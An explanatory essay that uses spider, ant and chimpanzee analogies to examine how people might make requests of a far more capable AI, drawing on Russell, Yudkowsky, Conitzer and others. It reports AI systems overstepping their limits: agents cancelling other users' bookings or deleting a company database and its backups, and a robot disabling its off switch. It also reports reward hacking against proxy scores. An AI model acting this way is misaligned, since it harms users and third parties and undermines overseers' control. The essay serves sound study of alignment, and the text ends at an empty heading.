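# Animals asking humans for help: what spider, ant and chimpanzee analogies show about directing a smarter AI

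## What the animal analogies claim

A dog with ear mites pushes its sore ear into its owner's hand, wanting a scratch. The owner scratches it, notices dark crumbs in the ear canal, and the next day drives the dog to a vet, who prescribes drops. The dog dislikes the car, the vet and, most of all, the drops. A few weeks later the itching is gone, but the dog has probably never connected the relief with the drops.

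Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use scenes like this, usually with a spider, an ant colony or a chimpanzee in place of the dog, to think about how people should make requests of a far more capable AI. The scenes assume that the animal is to the human as people would be to a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly this meaning, though *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, calls the definition fuzzy.

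The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, takes the proportion to an extreme, with AI "that is to us as we are to ants". He explains that the analogy is useful because a superintelligence would probably have options that no human has dreamed of. A human author cannot give an example of one, but can easily describe an option that no ant has dreamed of. People already use familiar systems to picture unfamiliar ones. For example, Gentner (2025) notes in *Analogy* that they often reason about electric current by thinking of flowing water. However, nobody can yet check the ant analogy against a superintelligence in the way that anyone with a meter can check the water analogy against a real wire.

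### Askers, helpers and requests

The *asker* is the less capable party, which wants something done, and the *helper* is the more capable party it turns to. The *capability gap* is the difference between what the two can understand, plan and do. When a dog with mites turns to its owner, the dog is the asker and the owner is the helper. The owner knows that mites exist and that a vet can supply something to kill them, but the dog doesn't know either of these things.

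The gap in intelligence between asker and helper has many dimensions. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He notes that things that vary in many ways can still be ranked, as most people would rank a mansion above a shack. *Don't Fear the Reaper* recommends dropping the word "intelligence" and looking at particular tasks, where performance is easier to specify. That is sensible advice for requests, since the gap that matters is the one on the requested task. A wide gap also makes it harder for the asker to judge helpers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, remarks that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot. It therefore would not know which of them to ask for help with a physics problem.

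A *method request* specifies the steps to take. A dog that puts its ear in its owner's hand is saying, roughly, "scratch here". An *outcome request* specifies the result and leaves the method to the helper. "Make the itching stop" would be one, but the dog has no way to say it. The *option set* is all the actions the helper could take under a given request. "Scratch here" leaves the owner a choice between fingers and a brush, while "make the itching stop" allows ear drops, but also heavy sedation and cutting off the ear.

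Stuart Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, gives a parallel example in which someone orders a robot to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so its options include disabling its off switch and tasering the other customers in Starbucks, which a person who wants coffee wouldn't think to rule out.

A *proxy* is a stated or measured target that stands in for what the asker really wants. If the owner judges the treatment by how often the dog scratches, scratching is the proxy. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to diverge from the real aim when someone pursues it hard. A plastic cone around the dog's neck stops the scratching but leaves every mite alive. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave *Prospect* magazine a commercial example. A machine told to sell more IVF services might encourage people to put off having children, because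 some of them will then need IVF. Rahwan commented that only a very villainous human would think of this, and that the people who built the machine would not even know.

*Alignment* means getting an AI to act as the people it serves want. Training a chatbot not to produce harmful material is a modest present-day example. In Conitzer's strict sense, humans aligned with ants would do what the ants want by the ants' own concepts, which is different from looking after ants well as humans understand it. Similarly, an owner who has a dog neutered may be taking excellent care of it, but the operation is not alignment with the dog in this sense.

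### What a request needs in order to succeed

Asking for help works only if the asker can express the request, the helper understands it, the helper is willing, and the asker can tell whether the helper has done it. Cases differ a good deal in which of these conditions fails, so they are useful for comparing the spider, the ants and the chimpanzee with each other and with people who use AI.

The dog is bad at expressing what it needs. It can indicate a place and a familiar remedy, but the request would have failed if the owner had done only what the dog asked. The main reason to name a result instead is that an asker can only request methods it already knows about.

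A more capable helper has the advantage in understanding what is wanted. The dog's owner understood more than the dog conveyed. Russell wants to build machines that do something similar. They would begin uncertain about what people want and learn it mainly by watching what people choose. They would also have to allow for human limits. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against an AI program, but a good observer should not conclude that he wanted to lose.

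In the dog's case, willingness to help comes from affection. A helper can also be unwilling without being hostile. Russell jokes about a household robot that hears its owner is starving, explains that people in South Sudan are in more urgent need, and leaves the owner to make their own dinner. Conitzer sets aside the question of willingness. He assumes an AI that follows its instructions and asks whether people could give it sensible ones.

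The last condition is easy to overlook because the dog meets it so well. The dog does not understand the drops, but it knows when its ear has stopped itching. If the vet had vaccinated it against rabies, it would have felt only the needle and would never have learned what it was for. So an asker can sometimes check a result without understanding the method, provided it can notice the result. King Midas, another of Russell's examples, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and discovered his mistake when his food turned to gold.

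Russell's main safeguard depends on people noticing the machine's mistakes. A machine that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let a person switch it off, since the person will presumably do so only if the machine is doing something wrong. Russell says one can prove that people are better off with such a machine than without it. The reasoning is attractive for a robot that fetches coffee, but the safeguard helps less when the person cannot see that anything has gone wrong, because then nobody will switch the machine off.

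As the capability gap widens, the helper probably understands better what the asker wants. But the asker cannot express any more than before, and there are more results that it cannot check.

### The more familiar argument about domination

Writers on AI more often use animals to argue that a smarter species ends up deciding the fate of a weaker one. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a fable about sparrows that set out to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant. Russell describes "the gorilla problem", in which the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to humans, and gorillas would think this a terrible idea if they could consider it. Those comparisons are about whether the stronger party will serve the weaker one at all. In the analogies about asking for help, the stronger party is assumed to be willing, and the question is what the weaker one should say.

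The gorilla analogy has remained in use for years. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024), a newspaper-style commentary, opens with it, and Russell was still explaining the problem in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of CEO. Because people have argued over the analogy for so long, it is also a good example of how to test one.

### How to test an analogy

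The usual tool for analysing an analogy comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who in 1966 proposed listing the features of the two cases in parallel columns. She called the rows with known likenesses the positive analogy and those with known differences the negative analogy. The remaining rows, the neutral analogy, hold points that are true of the first case but not yet settled for the second. The terms go back to John Maynard Keynes. An argument by analogy picks one of these unsettled points and infers that it is true of the second case too.

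The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates the layout with an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too.

The number of likenesses does not show whether this inference is sound. Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected to the inferred feature in the familiar case, and that no known difference remove anything essential to that connection. The comparison of heat to a fluid shows why the second condition matters. Heat passes from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid would, and for a time physicists thought it was one. Then James Joule and others showed that heat converts into work. The comparison had mostly depended on heat being conserved as it flows, as a fluid is, and this discovery showed that it is not.

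The causal rule is probably a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and guessed that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He was right, though he knew of no cause linking the thirteenth to the other twelve. A more useful correction, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that which differences count as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw, so a difference can undermine one argument from a comparison without affecting another.

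In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton doubts that any general scheme can separate strong analogies from weak ones. He argues that a warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped a physicist of the early nineteenth century, because the analogy between heat and a fluid looked strong until experiments showed otherwise. Norton thinks a fact about the two cases justifies an analogy between them, and someone has to discover that fact.

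Critics of the gorilla argument have attacked it at both of Hesse's weak points. Carlsmith finds it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so intelligence alone does not seem to produce control. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. Campanella's own version of the story fits this objection, since in it the gorillas' ancestors start the human line "by pure chance". Carlsmith still thinks that building agents much more intelligent than people calls for extreme caution, but he bases this on other arguments.

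In the newsletter essay *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Mike Brock (2026) wants interviewers to ask which of the animal's properties a speaker is attributing to the software, and how anyone established them. He thinks the gorilla analogy depicts helplessness but omits the capacities that would cause it. This is a fair criticism of the argument from domination, but it applies less to the analogies about asking for help. Those assume a helper that can do things the asker could not have thought of and may be unable to check, without needing to explain how one party overpowers the other.

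Set out in Hesse's way, the asking analogies look like this before any particular animal comes in:

| | Animal asks human | People ask a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | The helper is far more capable in nearly every field | The same, by definition |
| Known difference | The two share no full language | The two share written language |
| Known difference | The asker had no part in making the helper | People build the helper |
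| Not yet settled | Some of the helper's actions lie beyond anything the asker could learn to understand | Perhaps the same, or perhaps people could follow every action with enough time and assistance |

Conitzer admits the difference in the third row and calls the analogy "very much broken" on that point. He uses it anyway because he is asking what a good arrangement between ants and humans would look like, not how it could come about. That is reasonable if the importance of a difference depends on the conclusion being drawn. The same difference matters more for Carlsmith, who wants to know whether people will keep control.

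The bottom row is harder to deal with because the ant comparison relies mostly on it. If people could learn to follow whatever a superintelligence does, they would be like a patient with a good doctor, which is uncomfortable at times but very different from being an ant. Conitzer does not see how anyone could be confident that people could learn this, and he notes that they still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively a century after its discovery. The example only partly supports him, because physicists who find the theory baffling can still test its predictions in a laboratory, much as the dog could tell that its ear had stopped itching.

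## A spider asks for a better web

The only way a garden spider knows to get food is to build a web and wait in it. Suppose it eats 8 flies a day, wants more, and can make one short request of the garden's owner, who is willing to help and takes the request literally. The table uses invented numbers to compare four requests the spider might make.

| Request | What the person does | Flies caught a day | Flies eaten a day | Other effects |
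|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 8 | 8 | None |
| "Thicken my web" | Adds fine threads to the web | 12 | 12 | None |
| "Catch as many flies here as possible" | Hangs flypaper all round the web | 600 | 0 | The spider starves |
| "See that I eat as many flies as possible" | Seals the spider in a jar and keeps it stocked | 40 | 40 | No freedom and no mate |
| "See that I eat well, stay free and can breed" | Puts a lamp beside the web | 30 | 30 | None |

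"Thicken my web" is a method request, and the other three are outcome requests. The method request brings only a small gain, because there is a limit to how much anyone can improve a web. The lamp helps far more, because insects gather around it at night and fly into the threads. But a spider would never ask for a lamp, because it doesn't know that people can make light.

The spider's request, which led to the flypaper, was an easy mistake to make. The spider could eat every fly it had ever caught, so it had no reason to care whether it asked to catch more flies or to eat more. The difference mattered only when someone caught flies without using a web. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem in training language models. Developers cannot directly measure the quality they want, so they train on a proxy score. Early on, higher scores go with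 better answers. Harder training then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the data behind the score, and for those answers the score starts to reward superficial features.

In the jar, the spider gets something it wants but loses things it didn't mention. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) distinguishes two similar failures in AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, follows a request literally, with bad results. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. A "golem" does what the user meant but causes widespread harm in the process. Asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd everyone else out of the queue. The flypaper is closer to the first failure and the jar to the second, though one botched task can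 involve both.

### Options, proxy and value

The spider's problem has a simple general form. Let *A* be the option set, *P* the score of each action on the proxy, and *V* its real value to the asker. The helper picks the action in *A* with the highest *P*. If *A* grows into a larger set *B*, every old action is still available, so the best score cannot fall:

$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{a \in B} P(a) \ge \max_{a \in A} P(a)$$

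Nothing similar holds for *V*. Suppose *P* is the number of flies caught and *V*, crudely, the number eaten. If the helper can only leave the web alone or thicken it, the best *P* is 12, and *V* is also 12. Adding flypaper to the options raises the best *P* to 600 and lowers *V* to 0. Adding the lamp as well changes neither number, even though the lamp is the best option for the spider, because a helper that maximizes catches will still choose flypaper.

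A method request keeps *A* small. The proxy still matters a little, since a person who only cares about thickness might weave a web so dense that flies see it and avoid it. But the result can be no worse than that of the worst action in *A*, and a spider knows roughly how bad a web can be. An outcome request adds actions to *A* that the spider has never encountered, some wonderful and some fatal, so the result depends heavily on *P*. A spider getting by on 8 flies therefore has good reason to prefer the method request, while a starving spider whose web is already as thick as is useful has much less to lose by making an outcome request.

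*P* only has to be right about the action it scores highest, and can differ from *V* elsewhere. But a helper searching for the highest score will also find any action that *P* scores highly by mistake. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and collide. The AI's values are the same except that it gives the collision 1.0, so it will choose the collision.

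They prove that this can happen in any finite set of outcomes, provided people rate some outcomes above others and none as perfect. A proxy that is wrong about a single outcome can then lead to the worst one. Ten switches, for example, have 1,024 settings, and an AI could match people's values on 1,023 of them and still cause a disaster. If people consider several outcomes perfect, the proxy has to be wrong about all of those too. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, not that they are typical. A random error about one setting in 1,024 would usually be harmless.

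Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, get a stronger result for proxies that leave out some of what the asker values, as the spider's request for food did. In their model, resources are limited, so more of one good thing eventually means less of another. A robot keeps increasing the things its target includes, and if it ever settles, everything the target omits will be at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the asker's well-being ends up below any chosen level. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall very low.

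One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but measure only the first two. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for variety and well-being, the total is 16. Shifting resources towards the measured pair raises the total until all four reach 5, which gives 20. If the shift continues until variety and well-being reach zero, the total drops to about 14. An asker who tests such a request only briefly will therefore see it working.

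### The mother in the burning building

In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a person does the asking. They are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a small time machine to keep resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It does not understand English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

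The device also has a regret button and steers away from futures in which the user presses it. But a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother might instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Each added rule removes one action from *A*, and the device then picks the remaining action that scores highest on *P*. The user wanted the mother alive, unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her family. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but probably not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The request sounds safe to people only because they would never consider the terrible ways of carrying it out.

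The obvious reply is that people make short requests of each other all day without disastrous results. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a friend who goes to get you coffee will not come back with a bag of raw beans, or with a cup snatched from a stranger, although you ruled out neither. The friend works out what you mean from the situation and shared culture as well as from your words, which linguists call pragmatics. The Outcome Pump cannot do this, so the story is a poor guide to helpers that can.

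Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that specifying what people value has turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. He found that the language model GPT-4 generally did what he intended, even where his literal words allowed something else, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026) explains why a short text could be enough to specify values. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has already learned a great deal about human morality, so the text only needs to refer to it. The AI company Anthropic found that asking a model to be as harmless and ethical as possible worked surprisingly well, although the document it now uses to describe the behaviour it wants is about 22,000 words long.

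This reply contradicts Yudkowsky's essay less than it seems to, because the essay already allows for a genie that shares all your standards, which you could simply ask for whatever you ought to want. A short wish can be safe if the helper supplies the rest of the morality. In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky explained that the essay was about how much an AI would need to *want*, and that he had never doubted a superintelligence could understand human values. One commenter on Barnett's essay observed that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction but doesn't solve the problem either. Another answered that a language model inside the system could have all the context of the decision, which a stranger on the phone lacks.

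Barnett seems right about ordinary requests. The claim that no short wish is safe is too strong for a helper that understands the asker and acts on that understanding, but understanding alone is not enough. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Another agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database along with all the backups. Raghavan and Schneier blame a poor grasp of the unstated context that makes a request sensible. That could explain the database deletion, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gym booking, because a current language model could probably say, if asked, that the other members would object. It seems more likely that the agent had the relevant knowledge and booked the class anyway.

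A human helper would handle some of the spider's requests well. Almost anyone would guess that it wants flies to eat, and would put the flypaper away. A helper is less certain to rule out the jar, since plenty of people keep spiders in glass tanks and believe they are looking after them well. Schneier and Raghavan note that two people are more likely to misunderstand each other the more they differ in age, culture and background, and a gardener and a spider differ in nearly everything. Language models at least learned from human writing, so they have a better basis for guessing what people mean than a gardener has for guessing what a spider means.

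### Adding limits or asking for a plan

An asker that does not want to rely entirely on the helper's judgement can add limits when it asks for an outcome. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, treat such requests as a problem for requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do. They consider two defects in a specification, ambiguity and incompleteness. Writing the specification in formal logic reduces ambiguity, but somebody still has to connect a word like "paperclip" to real objects. They know of no general solution for incompleteness.

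The spider's last request is a goal with two limits, both about the spider's own life. A spider can set limits like these because it can ask to stay free without knowing what a jar is. It could not ask for "no flypaper", and judging by the Outcome Pump, that would do little good anyway, because banning one method leaves all the others. The spider will still miss any danger it has never had to think about. The lamp in the table is harmless only by assumption. A real lamp might attract something that eats spiders, and the request would have allowed that too.

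Asking for a plan first would do little to protect a spider. The person might offer to put up "a very sticky sheet that catches 600 flies a day", and to the spider this would sound like the best web ever made. Checking a plan only works if the asker can foresee what the plan would do to it. People can often do this with a builder's plans for an extension, but they could do it much less reliably with a superintelligence's plans for the economy.

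Consulting people also takes time. In an exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a reference page about AI that carries out limited orders, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI will soon be at a great disadvantage if people have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. He suggested that it should consult them only occasionally and otherwise predict what they would say. He thought that most wrong predictions would be harmless, and that the AI would need only a weak model of people to predict that they won't give instructions that get them killed. Yudkowsky worried instead that the AI's search might turn up an extreme plan that a person would approve by mistake. The AI would then predict the approval correctly, and the plan would kill the person.

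The flypaper is a small version of Yudkowsky's case. A person who could perfectly predict the spider's answers would predict that it would say yes to the flypaper. Christiano's proposal saves the asker a lot of time, but predicting what an ignorant asker would approve doesn't catch the problems that the asker would miss.

### Asking for less

Another possibility is to ask for a modest amount. Arbital describes tasks that an AI can complete with limited effort and then stop. If someone asks for one pink car, the AI paints one car pink. This works only if further effort earns no further credit, so the request can't be for "as many as possible". The spider could ask to eat 12 flies a day. A thicker web would be enough, and the person would have no reason to aim for 40.

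A spider can easily make this request, since it knows when it is full, but a jar stocked with 12 flies meets the target as well as the web does. A helper that wanted to be certain of 12 might even prefer the jar, because no fly can escape from it. Nate Soares, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, made a related point in a 2017 talk that Barnett quotes, using the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in Disney's *Fantasia*. Soares thought it fairly realistic that a capable system with such an order would go to extreme lengths to ensure the cauldron was full. A modest target removes one reason for extreme actions, but it does not determine which of the actions that meet it the helper will take.

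A designer can also limit how hard the helper searches. A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. Cross and colleagues favour such designs over relying only on training before an AI is released. The railway AI might then leave the trains on a safe route, though it would still sometimes choose the crash if the crash were in the top fraction. The benefit depends on which other actions are in that fraction. If the person ranks ways of catching flies and the top tenth consists of different brands of flypaper, choosing among them at random will not feed the spider.

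The last of these middle courses is to add "and leave everything else as it is". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds everything its target omits at the starting level, and the target values the rest correctly, then any gain on the target is a real gain for the asker. The clause would have ruled out the jar, which takes away the spider's freedom, and the flypaper, which cuts its meals from 8 to none. The spider wouldn't have needed to know that either existed, so this is probably the most useful addition for an asker with very few words.

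Nobody could obey the spider's clause literally, though. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) considers an AI that must have no effect on the world except through its answers to questions. Its spinning hard drive moves things outside the computer by minute distances, and in a chaotic world tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. The AI would break an absolute ban on effects whatever it did, so the ban cannot guide it. The spider's helper has the same problem, since a lamp changes the garden at night and even the thicker web leaves four fewer flies for the birds. The helper has to decide which changes matter, which requires knowing something about what the asker values.

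A rough version may still be good enough. In the exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky argued for teaching an AI to avoid needless effects and to report the large ones it expects, so that people can check them. He thought this would be far from trivial, but more likely than not much easier than building an AI that decides for itself what is good. The spider needs even less from the gardener, who only has to regard moving it into a jar as a large change.

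Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an asker who can check the results from time to time and change the target or switch the robot off. They can guarantee an improvement if the robot wastes nothing, the asker keeps choosing the things it currently cares about most, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for the asker to react. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe instruction in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The spider could correct the robot this way after getting the flypaper, because it would soon be hungry. A few shared words could help a lot, as AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* suggests they would in trade between ants and people. The jar is more dangerous because the spider is well fed there and has no immediate reason to complain. A garden spider has one autumn to mate, so if it doesn't notice until November that no male has come, a second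 request will be too late.

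## Humans who serve ants

The spider made a single request of a person who had only a garden to work with, but Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow put the whole human species to work. He describes this in seven short memoirs, each by a human who serves the ants under a different set of instructions. The humans always carry out their instructions, and he asks whether the ants could have chosen ones that led to what the ants themselves would call a success. None of the seven sets strikes him as completely satisfactory.

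### The ground rules

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, split the alignment problem into a normative part (which values to give an AI) and a technical part (how to give it those values). Conitzer assumes that the ants have solved the technical part. He points out holes in the stories, which don't explain, for example, how these humans learned to write memoirs.

The ants' own concepts are still the measure of success. He chose this measure because people who talk about aligning AI usually expect to keep a good deal of control over what happens.

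The ants must also stay roughly as they are, an assumption he calls "no cyborgs and no biohacking". They may gain knowledge and tools, and the humans may communicate with them as best they can, but nobody may give an ant a bigger brain. Without this rule, the humans could try to make the ants clever enough to manage on their own.

He doesn't discuss whether the arrangement is fair to the humans, though readers will probably feel sorry for a species that spends its existence guarding anthills. The humans stand for AI, and he takes no position on whether an AI should be free.

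### Five sets of instructions

In the first memoir, the humans have fixed tasks. They build bridges for their colonies and spear any anteater that comes near. When ants start dying in large numbers for no visible reason, the humans carry on with their usual work, not especially troubled, and the colonies collapse. The humans have never studied disease because it was not one of their tasks. An AI limited to jobs that people already know how to describe would have the same weakness. It might do all of those jobs better than a person could and still miss the most important job because it wasn't among them.

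The humans in the second memoir can act as they like, but they get deep satisfaction from killing an anteater beside a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover a large part of the land, and release them next to the colonies in order to spear them. Now and then an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which upsets the humans, but the scheme still gives them the most satisfaction on average. Their reward no longer serves its purpose, as happened with the spider's count of flies. Conitzer adds that the usual stories, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, make the mistake look obvious in hindsight. The ants, however, could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. People might be equally unable to find out what a superintelligence had done to them.

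In the third memoir, which has no farms, the humans may learn whatever they like in their free time, but their work for the ants stays the same. When a fungus attacks the colonies, the humans soon identify it but do nothing about it. As the ants die there are fewer bridges to build, so the humans have even more time for study. An AI could end up like this if it learned by copying demonstrations, since no ant has ever demonstrated how to treat a fungus. The same could happen if its instructions forbade it to act on theories that people cannot understand.

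In the fourth memoir the humans may only give advice. They get quite good at telling the ants where food and predators are, although an ant that knows where an anteater is can't always escape it. They cannot explain infectious disease at all, and the fungus spreads. The humans here correspond to an AI that only answers questions, and Conitzer names the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues as a detailed version. He wonders whether such an AI would try to acquire more computing power to improve its answers, and whether people would resist the temptation to let it act. He then assumes that the restriction holds, to show that it would still have drawbacks.

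How much the ants lose by getting only advice depends on whether they have to understand it or only follow it. A patient can take antibiotics on a doctor's word without knowing what bacteria are. Suppose the resin of a certain tree kills the fungus. Humans who can tell ants where to find food could announce food on the far side of a patch of resin, and the whole colony would walk through it. That would save the ants, but the message would be false, and humans who can send ants wherever they like are doing more than informing them. Advice-only AI is attractive because people decide what to do with the advice, but if they can only follow it blindly, the AI is in effect deciding for them.

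The humans of the fifth memoir may act on their theories, but only in ways the ants can recognise. They turn infected ants away from the colony and keep other ants from going near them. An ant can recognise being turned around even if it can't understand why. This holds the fungus back for a while, but the humans can't use an antifungal because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies eventually collapse. An AI limited to steps familiar to people would be in the same position. Conitzer doubts that the restriction would rule out all the earlier tricks. Humans who still enjoyed killing anteaters might turn ants towards one in order to rescue them at the last moment.

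### The antifungal and the anteater farm

The antifungal would help the ants more than anything else the humans might do, and the anteater farms are worse for them than having no humans around. The five arrangements treat the antifungal and the farms the same way.

| What the humans may do | Could they use an antifungal? | Could they farm anteaters? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | No | No |
| Whatever earns the reward | Yes | Yes |
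| Study freely but act as before | No | No |
| Give advice | No | No |
| Act in ways that ants recognise | No | No |

The answers match because an ant can understand neither an antifungal nor a farm. Limiting the humans to actions familiar to the ants rules out both, and without that limit both are possible. This is the dilemma behind the memoirs. Ants that allow only what they understand lose the treatment that would save them, but if they allow more, they cannot say which unfamiliar actions they want or check what the humans are doing.

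However, an ant might notice that one of the two actions leaves more ants dead. A rule about results could therefore distinguish the actions, which a rule about methods cannot do. The sixth memoir comes closest to this approach.

### The sacred Ant Hill

In that memoir the humans may do anything except change what matters most to the ants. The Ant Hill is a "sacred concept", so nobody may change the structure of a hill or move ants into space. The humans have filled Mars and many other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety. They guard against new diseases, are beginning to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and hope one day to steer the Earth out of danger as the sun ages. The ants know nothing of this. A similar approach to AI would forbid it to change what people care about most and leave everything else to its judgement.

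For the ants in the hill, this is a great improvement. Conitzer accepts that some readers might settle for it, but he has objections. It could be impossible to separate what the humans may change from what they may not, since even an antifungal alters what lives in an anthill. The ants' concepts may also not match anything real. In an example he borrows, people care what happens to ghosts, and an AI that serves them will not know what to do when it discovers that there are no ghosts.

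He is also uneasy about a universe in which all resources go to protecting one species on one planet. That problem seems easier to fix than the others. The humans keep expanding because nobody has told them how much safety is enough, and a limited task like one the spider might have set would let them stop.

His remaining objection is that the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, and this arrangement can never offer them that. But no ant has the concept of a planet, and the ants' own concepts are supposed to be the measure of success, so it is hard to see what they have missed. The objection works only if it also matters what the ants would want if they understood more, the question that causes so much trouble in the last memoir.

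### The Council

The narrator of the seventh memoir is a lowly engineer of ant spaceships. The ships carry ants at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly on board and the travellers see other colonies develop faster. The factor is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where *v* is the ship's speed and *c* the speed of light. At 99.5 per cent of the speed of light it is about 10, so an ant that ages one year on the trip returns to colonies that have aged ten. The ants never asked for this. A body called the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decided that they would probably want it, though its members disagreed. The Council gave up asking the ants about such things long ago and now interprets their behaviour. It has moved on to what they would want in "Schrödinger's Ant scenarios", after the cat in the physicist's famous thought experiment.

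The Council is trying to find the ants' *idealised preferences*, meaning what they would want if they knew and understood more. The best-known proposal to direct an AI by idealised preferences is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he said but hardly helped him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

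He then extends the idea to everyone. An AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these wishes agree. In judging agreement, it could give more weight to a strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of people than to a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

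Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person who is supposed to have it. The distance is short for Fred, who would accept box B as soon as someone explained. At medium distance, a person would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, the person as they are now could not understand the wish, just as an ant could not understand anything to do with relativity.

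Conitzer connects the Council with Russell's proposal for machines that learn what people want by watching them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that preferences are so central to this field because "human values" is too vague a term to give a machine, and preferences define it more precisely.

Watching works well when behaviour depends on the preference in question. Let θ be the hypothesis that ants would want to travel near the speed of light, and *b* everything the Council has seen ants do. Bayes' rule gives the probability it should then assign to θ:

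$$P(\theta \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(b)}$$

Ants presumably forage, fight and dig in the same way whether or not θ is true. Then *P*(*b* | θ) equals *P*(*b*), so the two cancel and the Council's probability for θ does not change. If it began at 50 per cent and watched a million ants for a century, it would still be at 50 per cent. The Council could get further by assuming some link between foraging and a taste for travel, but that assumption would come from its own human judgement.

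Yudkowsky gives a related warning about everyday life. He says a helpful person should not act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people guess badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thought an AI would need different precautions, but the members of the Council are human, so the warning applies well to them.

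Even behaviour that carries information is hard to interpret. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, argues that machines need to grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones. The Council would likewise need to grasp antlike concepts. An ant that turns away from an infected nestmate might be avoiding danger or just a smell. According to *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025), people can at least guess at the motives of bats and bees, because all animals share basic biology, many needs and many hazards. The paper predicts that AI agents with general intelligence will be much harder for people to interpret. An AI would presumably have the same difficulty with people, so in this respect it would be worse off than the Council. But it could learn from human writing, and the Council has no equivalent from ants.

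The Council also has to decide whose preferences to look for, since a worker, a queen and a colony might want different things. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, cites an argument that designers must decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them, because they cannot leave these choices to the AI. He also warns that an AI that tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could create vast numbers of digital minds that are very easy to please. Similarly, the Council could breed ants that want only what it already provides. Moret would have the AI consider only those who exist when it makes each decision, so that it cannot create others to outvote them.

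### What would an ant want if it understood physics?

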